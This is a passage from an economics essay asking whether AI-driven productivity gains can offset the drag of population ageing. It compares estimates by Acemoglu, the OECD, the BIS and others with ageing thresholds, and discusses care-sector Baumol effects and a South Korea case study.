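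This objection applies more strongly to a shrinking population than to an ageing one. Retired people still buy things, so in an ageing country the number of workers falls faster than the number of customers. Firms can also sell abroad, at least until the world's population shrinks too. In the Second World War results, losing people of all ages went with lower income per person, while losing mainly young men went with higher income. This fits the distinction, though it may be weak evidence.

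### Studies that found the opposite

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states and found that ageing slowed growth. Kenny reports in *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world?* that it took 0.3 percentage points off annual growth between 1980 and 2010. Only a third of that came from slower growth in the workforce, and the rest came from lower labour productivity, which Acemoglu and colleagues expect ageing to raise.

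Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result in an appendix, finding that a 10% rise in the share of people over 60 lowered growth in income per person by about 5% over a decade. The effect vanished when they removed the controls for each state's mix of industries. Leaving out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C. cut the estimate by a third, and the result could then have been due to chance.

Their own result is sensitive to the same industry controls. Adding them to the two 30-year comparisons of American wages lowers the gain from 11 log points to 7. Allowing each area its own trend as well leaves only 2 points, which could be chance. The industry controls therefore weaken the case that low birth rates help, while strengthening the case that ageing does harm.

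Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that already had long lives and low fertility by 1990. Those with a higher ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to people aged 20 to 49 grew more slowly over the next 30 years. When Acemoglu and colleagues replicated the study, a 10% higher ratio went with about 0.35 percentage points less growth a year. They object that Hayashi used the level of the ratio instead of its change. When they used the change, the link to slower growth disappeared. Their own estimate for birth rates stayed about the same when they looked only at countries like those Hayashi studied.

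The right comparison depends on why ageing matters. If young people matter because they do a large share of the work, a change in their numbers should change output once. But if they matter because they come up with new ideas, their number affects productivity growth every year, and Hayashi's method makes sense. Hayashi argues that young workers do much of the research. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that young people are more likely to do manual work, where they compete with machines. Both can be true, since a country has far more manual workers than researchers but may depend on the researchers for new technology.

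### Fertility lower than any in the data

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, thinks even careful study of the past is a poor guide. If women have an average of 1.56 children, each generation is 76% the size of the one before, and about 40% of the population is left after a century. If they have 0.75, only 3.5% is left. A statistical study would count both as low fertility, but the data contain nothing like the second case. South Korea is already in the second situation. In the Works in Progress interview *the economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde puts its rate at around 0.7 and China's at slightly above 1.

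Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their evidence does not cover ageing as fast as China's. Their estimates also differ widely when extended to lower birth rates. If a country's birth rate fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per 100 people, the main 25-year estimate implies that output per adult would rise by 11 log points. An alternative in the appendix, which uses proportional changes in the birth rate, fits the past almost as well but implies a rise of 33 log points. Neither estimate can show how firms would cope if each generation of workers were less than half the size of the last.

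More countries are heading the same way. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, who examined 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in 219, with none levelling off. Most of the fall is in poorer countries, where wages are low and firms gain less by replacing workers with machines.

### Whether AI would continue the pattern

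Smith accuses Acemoglu of contradicting himself by saying that automation will make up for ageing and that AI will add little to productivity while pushing down wages. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by less than 0.53% over ten years, or about 0.05% a year. To make up for a birth rate one point lower, technology and capital had to add 9.6 log points over 30 years, or about 0.3% a year, which is about six times his estimate for AI.

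The two positions are partly compatible. The birth-rate study covers decades of progress in every kind of technology, whereas the AI estimate covers one technology over ten years. Automation may also lower wages where workers are plentiful and fill vacancies where they are scarce. But if Acemoglu's estimate for AI is right, other technologies must provide most of the productivity gains, and his study gives little reason to expect AI to make up for ageing. If AI proves much more productive than he estimated, the two positions no longer conflict.

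The OECD's baseline for 2060 takes its productivity growth from 2006–19, when many member countries were already ageing. It therefore already includes the effect of whatever firms did then to cope with a shortage of young workers, and only a stronger response would add to it.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, built a model of the world economy to test how much a shortage of workers affects the use of new machines. The model divides the world into 17 regions, and each decides every year whether to switch to its most automated technology. Regions with expensive labour and cheap capital switch sooner. Benzell and colleagues ran the model with the UN's 2017 population projections and then with its 2024 projections, which have 8.9% fewer people in 2100 than the earlier ones.

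The smaller population made little difference to which regions automated. Output per worker grew by 2.1% a year under both population projections, and world output in 2100 was 10% lower with the newer one, roughly in line with the fall in population. Capital moves freely between countries in the model, so unusually low fertility in one region barely changes wages there, though it encourages the region to automate. But if fertility is lower in a very large region that saves a lot, such as China, the whole world eventually has less capital, which can affect whether other regions automate.

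The two runs gave similar results, which is evidence against a strong response to scarce labour. But Benzell and colleagues set the pace of technical progress in advance, so in their model a shortage of workers can affect who buys the machines but not how good the machines become. Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage affects both.

In the model, the speed of AI matters much more than population change. In earlier work with the model, Benzell and Ye assumed that AI would raise the share of American income going to owners of capital from 34% to 60%. In that scenario, American output in 2050 was 71% higher than in the baseline, but world output hardly changed. Investment moved to the United States, while regions with cheap labour, including China, put off automating and fell behind.

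### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A smaller population could also slow technical progress, because fewer people would be making discoveries. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so each new discovery can benefit everyone. Paul Romer and other economists concluded that larger populations can sustain faster progress, and Michael Kremer found in 1993 that regions with faster population growth had faster technical progress. Most models of this relationship assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asked what happens when the population shrinks.

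In a simple version, each researcher adds the same percentage to productivity every year. If productivity now grows at a rate g, and the number of researchers falls by a fraction n each year, then

productivity growth after t years = g × (1 − n)^t

Growth fades towards zero, and all future growth adds up to about g/n. Here g is 0.7%, the OECD's figure for growth in output per worker, and n is the annual rate of population decline. If women have 1.56 children each, n is 0.9%, growth halves in 77 years, and productivity never gets much beyond 2.2 times today's level. If they have 0.75 children each, n is 3.35%, growth halves in about 20 years, and productivity rises by only 23% in total.

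The limit would be even lower if discoveries became harder to make, as they have in medicine. Kenny notes that American drug companies increased their research budgets ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per dollar fell by 80%.

A fall in the number of researchers is mainly a danger for the long run. If the number in the OECD fell by 8% by 2060, in line with the working-age population, productivity growth would slip only from 0.7% to about 0.64% a year. Countries can also use one another's ideas, and a better-educated world can produce more researchers from a smaller population. The share of the world's working-age people with at least a secondary education rose from less than 30% in 1980 to 70% in 2020. But five countries, led by China and the United States, accounted for 93% of patent applications by residents in 2020, and together they will have 184 million fewer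 people aged 20 to 64 by 2050.

AI that does research would change the result, because n would then measure the decline in all research, whether done by people or machines. Suppose AI does a tenth of the work and the number of human researchers falls by 0.9% a year. AI's contribution would have to grow by about 8% a year at first to keep the total from shrinking, and by less as its share grew. If it grew faster than that, productivity growth would rise even as the population fell. If the new ideas also made AI cheaper or better, each advance would add to the research effort behind the next.

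This works only to the extent that AI can replace the missing workers. If AI designs experiments but people still have to carry them out, a shortage of laboratory staff will limit the number of discoveries, no matter how many experiments AI designs.

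## How much AI adds to productivity growth

Most experiments with AI measure how much faster people finish one kind of task, such as answering customers' questions or writing code. Whether AI can offset ageing depends on what such gains add up to across a whole economy. Economists usually estimate this from the number of tasks AI can do more cheaply and the amount it saves on each. Their estimates of the extra growth in output per worker range from about 0.1 to more than 3 percentage points a year, mostly because they disagree about how many tasks AI will change.

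### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose a company spends half its budget on wages, and its staff spend a tenth of their time writing reports. If AI cuts that time by 30%, the company saves 3% of its wage bill, or 1.5% of its total costs. It can produce as much as before with 1.5% less labour and capital, which is roughly a 1.5% rise in total factor productivity (TFP).

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this reasoning to a whole country. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one activity raises national productivity by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP. In his model,

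TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saved × labour's share of costs

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up. Only some of these are worth automating, because installing and running the software can cost more than it saves. The last term is needed because the savings come out of labour costs, which are only part of the cost of production.

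Acemoglu first released his estimate in 2024. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that 23% of those would be worth automating, and that AI would save 27% of the cost of each. Labour's share of costs, adjusted for the kinds of work that AI affects, was 53.5%. Multiplying these gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, about 0.07% a year. The first two numbers mean that AI changes fewer than 5% of all tasks. Acemoglu then lowered the total to less than 0.53%, because most experiments had tested easy tasks with a clear right answer. He has barely moved since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 he still expected about 0.55% over a decade.

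These figures are for TFP, while the thresholds for offsetting ageing are for output per worker. Output per worker rises by more, because firms buy more equipment when each machine earns them more. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, about one and a half times as much. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, allowing for extra investment, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* If the number of workers stays the same, that adds 0.11 to 0.16 points a year to growth in output per worker.

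### Why other estimates are higher

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in the same year and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and with those in three scenarios that Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors published on Anthropic's website in 2026. Korinek and his co-authors define the inputs slightly differently and measure cost savings in log points, and their scenarios cover only six years.

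| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saved | 27% | 40% | 30 log points | 45 log points | 80 log points |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain in total | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
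| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from the number of tasks where firms would use AI. Aghion and Bunel think AI can affect three times as many tasks as Acemoglu thinks it can, and that firms will find it worthwhile in about twice as large a share of them. Together, these differences multiply the estimated productivity gain by six and a half. Acemoglu would have got 4.3% over ten years if he had used their two task figures and kept his own for everything else, but 1% if he had used just their cost saving.

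*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), an OECD paper, uses a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI instead of the share of tasks worth automating. It covers the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan. The economists assume that AI improves performance by 30% on the tasks it helps with, which is the average of the three most precise experimental results. Other studies had found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. In a country where AI helps with 40% of tasks and 45% of firms use it, total factor productivity would rise by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 5.4% over ten years, or a little over 0.5% a year.

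Filippucci and colleagues count a firm as using AI only if it does so regularly in its core business, so occasionally writing an email with a chatbot doesn't count. They consider three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the medium pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. By 2034, between 30% and 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

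AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1 in the medium one and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast one, depending on the country. The United States and Britain, where AI-exposed industries such as finance are large, gain 0.4 to 1.3 points across the three scenarios. Italy and Japan gain 0.2 to 0.8. At its height in the 1990s, the computing boom added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth, so gains as large as those in the fast scenario have happened before.

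More recent reviews give similar numbers. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts the median of published estimates at about 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or about 0.75 points of growth in output per worker. Georgieva's forecast for advanced Asian economies is close to that, at 0.5 to 1 point. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the economists use the same formula and draw on the same few experiments.

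### What the estimates leave out

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people already do, so they can include the savings from writing a report more cheaply but not the value of a new product. Acemoglu thinks the large gains would come from new tasks. His example is the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He doubts that AI companies are building tools that create new tasks, and nobody has a good way to forecast how many such tools they will build.

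Acemoglu's paper also leaves out faster research. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *contra acemoglu on ai*, calls this the paper's biggest flaw, because a tool that speeds up discovery could raise growth every year, whereas making a task cheaper raises output once. It argues that productivity growth could double even with a modest change in which more fields make progress by running large AI models. In the United States, that would add about 2 percentage points a year, five times the higher threshold.

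There is evidence that AI has begun to speed up research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at America's central bank, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the use of the AI system AlphaFold to study proteins, and coding tools that accelerate AI research. These advances may not raise GDP quickly. A proof may have no commercial use for decades, and firms need years to turn a new material or drug into a product.

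The experiments are out of date too. The OECD's study bases its exposure figures on language models from 2023, and even its more generous version adds only software built on those models. Most of the studies behind the 30% gain measured how much faster people worked with an AI assistant. As of late 2026, the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carollo and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the tasks agents can finish keep getting longer, though they add that this is hard to translate into productivity in real workplaces.

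Someone who hands a whole day's work to an AI agent and spends an hour checking it saves nearly 90% of the time, far more than the 27% Acemoglu uses. But putting 90% into his formula and changing nothing else raises productivity by only 2.2% over ten years. That adds about 0.3 points a year to growth in output per worker, which is still below the higher threshold. Agents make a big difference only if they also increase the number of tasks that firms hand over to AI. They probably do, because they can combine many small steps that were not worth automating one by one.

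AI has also become cheaper. The price of using some leading models has dropped by more than 99%, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026). A task that was too expensive to automate in 2023 may be worth automating now. But participants in the IMF workshop covered by the note thought that uncertain regulation, cautious managers and distrust of AI were holding firms back more than cost was.

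These omissions make the 2024 estimates look too low as forecasts of what AI could do. But growth may not have risen as much as AI has improved, because the OECD's range also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

### If AI could do nearly all work

Amodei expects growth of 10% or more a year, which requires a different argument. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many people to run them. If AI and robots could run the machines and build more of them, this limit would disappear. A country could invest its extra output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest.

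AI could also do the research that improves AI. Whether progress would then accelerate without limit depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Each round of improvement is bigger than the last if doubling the research effort more than doubles AI's abilities; otherwise, the process fades out. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that such limitless acceleration is possible but not inevitable, because researchers still have to test new ideas and the returns may diminish.

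The usual reply is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the total. If every product needs a fixed mixture of tasks, and the people whom AI replaces move to the tasks that are left, then

output compared with before = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

where a is the share of work that AI takes over and k is how many times more cheaply AI does it. If AI takes over half of all work and does it ten times more cheaply, output rises by 82%. If AI then becomes a hundred times cheaper than people, output is still only 98% higher than before. It can never more than double, because the other half of the work takes as long as ever. Workshop participants drew the same lesson, that the share of tasks AI automates probably matters more for growth than how well it does each of them.

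By this formula, an economy could grow by 10% a year for 20 years only if AI took over at least 85% of today's work, including a good deal of physical work such as building, repairs and nursing. Kording and Marinescu, whose model the IMF note describes, divide the economy into work that people can do through a computer and work that needs someone to be there. As AI improves, growth in their model eventually levels off unless machines can also do the physical work. Growth is less limited if customers will buy more of whatever AI makes cheap, but better software cannot replace physical care such as washing a patient.

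Offsetting ageing takes far less than this. By the same formula, AI could make up for the OECD area's 4% loss of income from having a smaller share of people in work if it took over 4% of all work at negligible cost by 2060. To make up the whole 14% shortfall, it would have to take over 14% of all work. In both cases, this would have to come on top of the automation that would have happened anyway, and the people replaced would need to find other jobs. A country could therefore face severe bottlenecks and never come near 10% growth, but still grow faster than it used to.

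Acemoglu agrees with the optimists that automation could bring huge gains, but he told Fortune that this would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He thinks this is a long way off, because current models miss connections between fields and cannot sense the mood of a group.

Some people in the technology industry expect AI to match people at almost any mental task much sooner. At the IMF's workshop in December 2025, participants heard that parts of the industry already considered 8 to 10 years a conservative estimate. If that is right, AI would reach this level by about 2035, some ten years before the OECD expects ageing to slow growth most. AI could offset ageing even earlier, because it could do much more than 14% of all work before reaching that level.

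Investors do not seem to expect explosive economic growth soon. If they did, real interest rates should already have risen, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign of such a rise.

### What the productivity figures show so far

American productivity is growing at a healthy but not unusual rate. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It also rose by 2.1% in 2025, according to bureau figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Annual growth has averaged about 2% since 1947.

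Single quarters can give a very different impression, suggesting either a boom or a slump. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the latest quarter. The rate was 5.2% a year earlier and fell to 1.8% in the quarter after that.

The statistics are also too rough to show an effect as small as the thresholds. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated. That revision is twice the lower threshold, so AI could have been adding 0.1 points a year for three years without anyone being able to detect it.

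Carollo and colleagues judge from other evidence that AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the improvement began before generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, came into wide use. They also found that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all, which would be enough to explain a small effect. They still think large and lasting gains are likely.

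Some signs are more encouraging. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, where firms adopted AI early, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that company managers increasingly mention AI when explaining productivity gains to investors, though managers have an interest in making their AI spending look wise. Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. Such countries also tend to have good infrastructure and skilled workers, which could explain the difference without AI.

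AI's effect on investment is much easier to see than its effect on productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, business investment at 12.7%, and spending on computers and related equipment at 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Aldasoro and colleagues put American spending on data centres and on factories for computing equipment at about 0.8% of GDP.

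This spending does not show that AI makes workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Part of the money goes on imported chips, which add nothing to American output, and the boom has drawn resources away from housebuilding. If firms have overestimated the demand for AI, much of the equipment will be obsolete before it has earned back its cost.

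A delay between investment and results would be normal. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that the gains from technological revolutions face frictions and take time. Economists call one version of this the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising their work, which statisticians do not count as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. The J-curve is a plausible account of the years since 2023. But the first few years would look the same for a technology that never raised productivity, so we cannot use the J-curve to judge which of the estimates is right.

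### The estimates compared with the cost of ageing

The table compares each estimate with two thresholds for the OECD area: 0.1 points a year to offset the falling employed share, and 0.4 to restore the old growth rate. Figures marked with an asterisk are TFP estimates multiplied by 1.5. The brackets show how many years of ageing the total gain would cover, calculated as the yearly gain times the number of years it lasts, divided by the threshold. "To 2060" means all 37 years of the OECD's projection. The BIS and IMF figures have no end date, so the table uses an assumed ten years for both.

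| Estimate | Extra growth in output per worker (points a year) | Lasts | Reaches 0.1? | Reaches 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.11–0.16 | 10 years | Yes (11–16 years) | No (3–4 years) |
| Korinek, modest | 0.2* | 6 years | Yes (11 years) | No (3 years) |
| OECD 2025, Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 | 10 years | Yes (20 years or more) | Only with medium or fast adoption (5–20 years) |
| OECD 2024, United States | 0.4–0.9 | 10 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (10–22 years) |
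| OECD 2025, United States and Britain | 0.4–1.3 | 10 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (10–32 years) |
| BIS median | 0.75* | 10 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (19 years) |
| Georgieva (IMF), advanced Asia | 0.5–1.0 | 10 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (12–25 years) |
| Korinek, substantial | 0.8* | 6 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (11 years) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.0* | 10 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (25 years) |
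| Korinek, extreme | 3.2* | 6 years | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (to 2060) |
| Amodei | Total growth of 10–20% a year | "Sustained" | Yes (to 2060) | Yes (to 2060, within two years) |

The lowest estimate is that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth while the effect lasts. Whether it adds 0.4 depends mostly on how fast firms adopt it. All seven G7 countries would exceed 0.4 if AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did, but they would at best only just reach it if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. In the faster case, AI would restore the old growth rate, which Bassanini and colleagues consider unlikely, but only for about a decade or two.

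The thresholds are averages, and the countries that need the most help are often not the ones that gain most from AI. In the United States, the employed share falls by 0.4 percentage points by 2060, which would lower income per person by less than 1%. The AI gain Acemoglu estimates would offset that. Italy loses 0.36 points of growth a year to ageing, and ten years of AI gains at the top of the OECD's range for Italy would offset about 22 years of that loss. To offset the loss until 2060, Italy would need gains of about 1.3 points a year for ten years, and Germany would need about 0.9. Spain would need about 2.6, which is more than even Korinek's extreme scenario would deliver in total.

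South Korea is in between. If about 55% of its people had a job in 2023, the falling share of people in work lowers its growth by a little over 0.4 percentage points a year. Georgieva's range of gains for advanced Asian economies is higher, but ten years of them would offset only 12 to 23 years of ageing.

These comparisons assume that people who lose work to AI find other jobs. AI could raise output per worker but lower the share of the population in work. If it lowered that share by a further percentage point in the OECD area, income per person would be about 2% lower, which would cancel ten years of productivity gains at 0.2 points a year. In one of the IMF's scenarios, some discouraged workers leave the labour force. Aldasoro and colleagues report that unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the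 others, though they do not show that AI was the cause.

Most of the estimates cover ten years because forecasters were unwilling to look further ahead, but the gains could continue after that. Even in the OECD's fast scenario, about 40% of American firms would not yet be using AI in their core business in 2034, and some of them could adopt it later. New kinds of AI could also start a second wave of gains. Without later adoption or a second wave, growth would fall back in the late 2030s, before the worst years of the demographic slowdown, though people would keep the higher incomes they had gained. To add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth until 2060, AI would have to deliver 1.5 to 3 times the total gain in the OECD's medium scenario.

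## Whether the gains come in the industries, countries and age groups that need them

The estimates of how much AI adds to productivity are national averages. An ageing country most needs extra output in the work older people depend on, and needs people in their sixties to stay in their jobs. If AI mainly speeds up work in banks and software companies, a country's productivity could rise by the estimated average while it still has too few nurses.

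### Which industries can replace the workers who retire

In *Old workers, young machines*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Rees (2026) concludes that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, but that much depends on which industries are ageing. Machines replace people most readily in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health have older workers, employ many people and are harder to automate.

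Suppose 10 people retire from a town's hospital and 2 from its bank, while AI can take over the work of 2 people at the hospital and 10 at the bank. AI replaces as many workers as retire in total, but the hospital is 8 people short and the bank has 8 too many. Few bank clerks in their fifties will retrain as nurses, so most of the adjustment has to come from young people choosing nursing over banking, which takes decades.

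Health care jobs vary widely in how exposed they are to AI. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the Bank of Korea and the IMF, compares industries in 16 Asian countries by the share of workers whose jobs are highly exposed. Finance ranks highest and agriculture lowest, but health and social work also ranks high. Its exposed workers include doctors, whom AI is more likely to help than to replace. The people who lift, wash and feed patients are much less exposed. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) compares occupations using an American exposure scale from 0 to 100, on which web designers score 100 and hospital orderlies 4.

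In some countries, the gains better match the industries that need them. The Australian Industry Group, a business association, finds that Australia's oldest workforces are often in wholesale trade, manufacturing and transport. Factories and warehouses already use many robots, so machines there can take over more of retirees' work.

### Why care becomes more expensive

Suppose a country has 100 workers. Eighty make goods and 20 look after older people, and each produces one unit a day. AI doubles what each goods worker produces, but a carer can still look after only as many people as before. Wages in the goods industry double. Care homes have to match them or lose their staff, so a unit of care now costs two units of goods. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

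The higher price does not by itself increase care's share of spending. Everyone's wages have doubled, so 20 carers still cost 20% of the country's income. The share rises when people want more care. If ageing raises the number of carers needed to 30, care takes 30% of spending. Rising incomes can also raise the share without any ageing. If people wanted to keep buying four units of goods for each unit of care, a third of workers would have to be carers.

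A growing care sector also dilutes the gains from AI. If carers' productivity does not rise,

productivity growth in the whole economy = (1 − c) × productivity growth in the rest of it

where c is care's share of spending. To add 0.4 percentage points a year to the total, AI must add 0.5 points in the rest of the economy when c is 20%, and 0.57 points when c is 30%.

More expensive care does not make the country poorer. In the example, the 70 people who still make goods produce 140 units, compared with 80 before AI arrived and the 70 they would have produced without it. The country can easily afford the extra carers, but in many countries the government has to pay much of the bill.

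### How far robots could help with care

Robots would weaken the Baumol effect if they let each carer look after more people. In the example, robots would have to do a third of all care work for 20 carers to do the work of 30. Fetching laundry and delivering meals are good candidates for automation. Washing a frail person is much harder to automate, and for someone who lives alone, the carer's company is part of the service.

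Technology could also reduce the need for care. Lee and McKibbin (2026), in *Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring*, a volume of studies from Asian central banks, expect wearable sensors to detect diseases earlier and robots to help older people live independently. This would lower demand for carers even if carers worked no faster than they do now.

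Care also leaves little room for mistakes. A robot that completes 96% of its tasks may be good enough for a factory, where a worker can pick up whatever it drops. But if a carer's morning consists of 20 tasks, that robot would get through it without a failure only 44% of the time. To do so on 99 mornings out of 100, it would have to succeed at 99.95% of tasks. Homes also vary more than production lines, with different furniture, stairs and people in each.

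A robot that does only the safer jobs can still give carers in a care home more time for residents. It could carry towels, for example, since dropping them hurts nobody. Robots also have about twenty years to improve before the period when ageing slows growth most.

### How much of the loss AI could make up in South Korea

South Korea is ageing very fast and has strong technology companies, so it is a good test of whether AI can help where the need is greatest. Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032* reports that the Bank of Korea expects the number of people in work, leaving aside booms and slumps, to start falling in 2032. The OECD projects that the economy's potential growth will drop below 1% by 2041 and turn negative by 2058, according to a presentation published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

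Chang and colleagues estimate that ageing alone would reduce South Korea's output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, if men and women of each age kept working at today's rates. Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports that AI would cut this loss to 5.9% in the best of three scenarios. AI replaces some workers in all three, but its other effects differ. The last column below combines each scenario's gain from AI with the loss from ageing. For the best case, 0.835 × 1.126 = 0.940, a fall of 6.0%, which matches the reported figure except for rounding.

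| What else AI does | Rise in total factor productivity | Rise in output | Output in 2050 compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all work somewhat more productive | 2.1% | 4.2% | −13.0% |
| Helps the workers it does not replace | 1.1% | 8.4% | −9.5% |
| Both | 3.2% | 12.6% | −6.0% |

To cancel the whole loss, AI would have to raise output by almost 20%. Averaged over 27 years, ageing lowers output by about 0.7% a year, and AI raises it by between 0.15% and 0.45% a year. These figures leave out all other productivity growth, so they are not forecasts of how much Koreans will produce.

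South Korea does better on income per person, because its population is shrinking too. If there were a tenth fewer Koreans in 2050, ageing alone would lower output per person by about 7%. AI would then need to raise output by about 8% to offset that, which it does in two of the three scenarios.

The estimate of the loss may be too low, however. Chang and colleagues assume that labour receives 51.7% of national income, so losing 1% of labour reduces output by only about half a per cent. A 16.5% fall in output implies that the country loses about 30% of its labour. Output falls by much less than labour because the remaining workers have more machines each, but firms may not want to maintain so many machines for such a small workforce. If firms reduced their capital in line with the workforce, output would fall by nearly 30%, and even in the best scenario AI would make up less than a third of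 that.

Evidence from Korean companies so far gives little support to the larger estimates. Chang and colleagues examined a national survey of firms from 2017 to 2022, during which the share using AI rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. After adjusting for firms' size, age, industry and past performance, they found that firms using AI made more profit per employee, but not more revenue. Productivity gains appeared only in large, well-established firms. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so we can learn little from them about generative AI.

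Newer research finds that Koreans who use generative AI at work save nearly 4% of their working time, or about an hour and a half a week. If all of this time had become extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1 percentage point over the period studied, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. But Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reported in June 2026 that the Bank of Korea's researchers found the time saved had not raised productivity. Employees who finish a report early produce more only if they have other useful work to do. Companies may need to reorganise their work before they gain much, as the productivity J-curve would predict.

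In the South Korea chapter of Lee and McKibbin's volume, Jae Won Lee and three co-authors at the Bank of Korea model how a larger boost would affect the country's economy. They calculate that growth in 2040 would be 1.3 percentage points higher if birth rates and life expectancy had stayed at their 1991 levels. They then suppose that AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity by 0.5 points from 2025 to 2075. If output per worker rises by one and a half times as much, as in the OECD's estimates, this adds about 0.75 points to growth, a little over half of the growth lost to demographic change. Foreign investors would also put more money into the country, and government debt would grow more slowly.

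In another scenario, only the United States gets the boost. Investors then move money there to earn higher returns, and South Korea grows more slowly than it would have without AI. Koreans would earn more from their foreign assets, but companies would build fewer factories and offices in Korea. This is probably too pessimistic, because Korean firms can buy American AI services and share the productivity gains. But it does show why a country can lose by adopting AI late, even if the technology succeeds.

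### Whether other ageing countries are ready for AI

The IMF ranks countries by how prepared they are for AI, based on their digital infrastructure, capacity for innovation, skills and labour policies, and regulation. The table shows this ranking beside the UN's population projections, both taken from Lee and McKibbin.

| | Share aged 65 and over, 2023 | Share in 2050 | Preparedness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
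| Singapore | 13.1% | 26.8% | Highest in the world |
| Japan | 29.6% | 37.5% | Above the average for advanced economies |
| South Korea | 18.3% | 39.7% | Above the average for advanced economies |
| China | 14.3% | 30.9% | Between the emerging and advanced averages |
| Thailand | 14.7% | 29.6% | Between the emerging and advanced averages |
| Vietnam | 8.6% | 20.0% | Slightly above the emerging average |
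| Sri Lanka | 11.7% | 20.3% | Below the emerging average |
| Laos | 4.5% | 9.9% | Below the emerging average |

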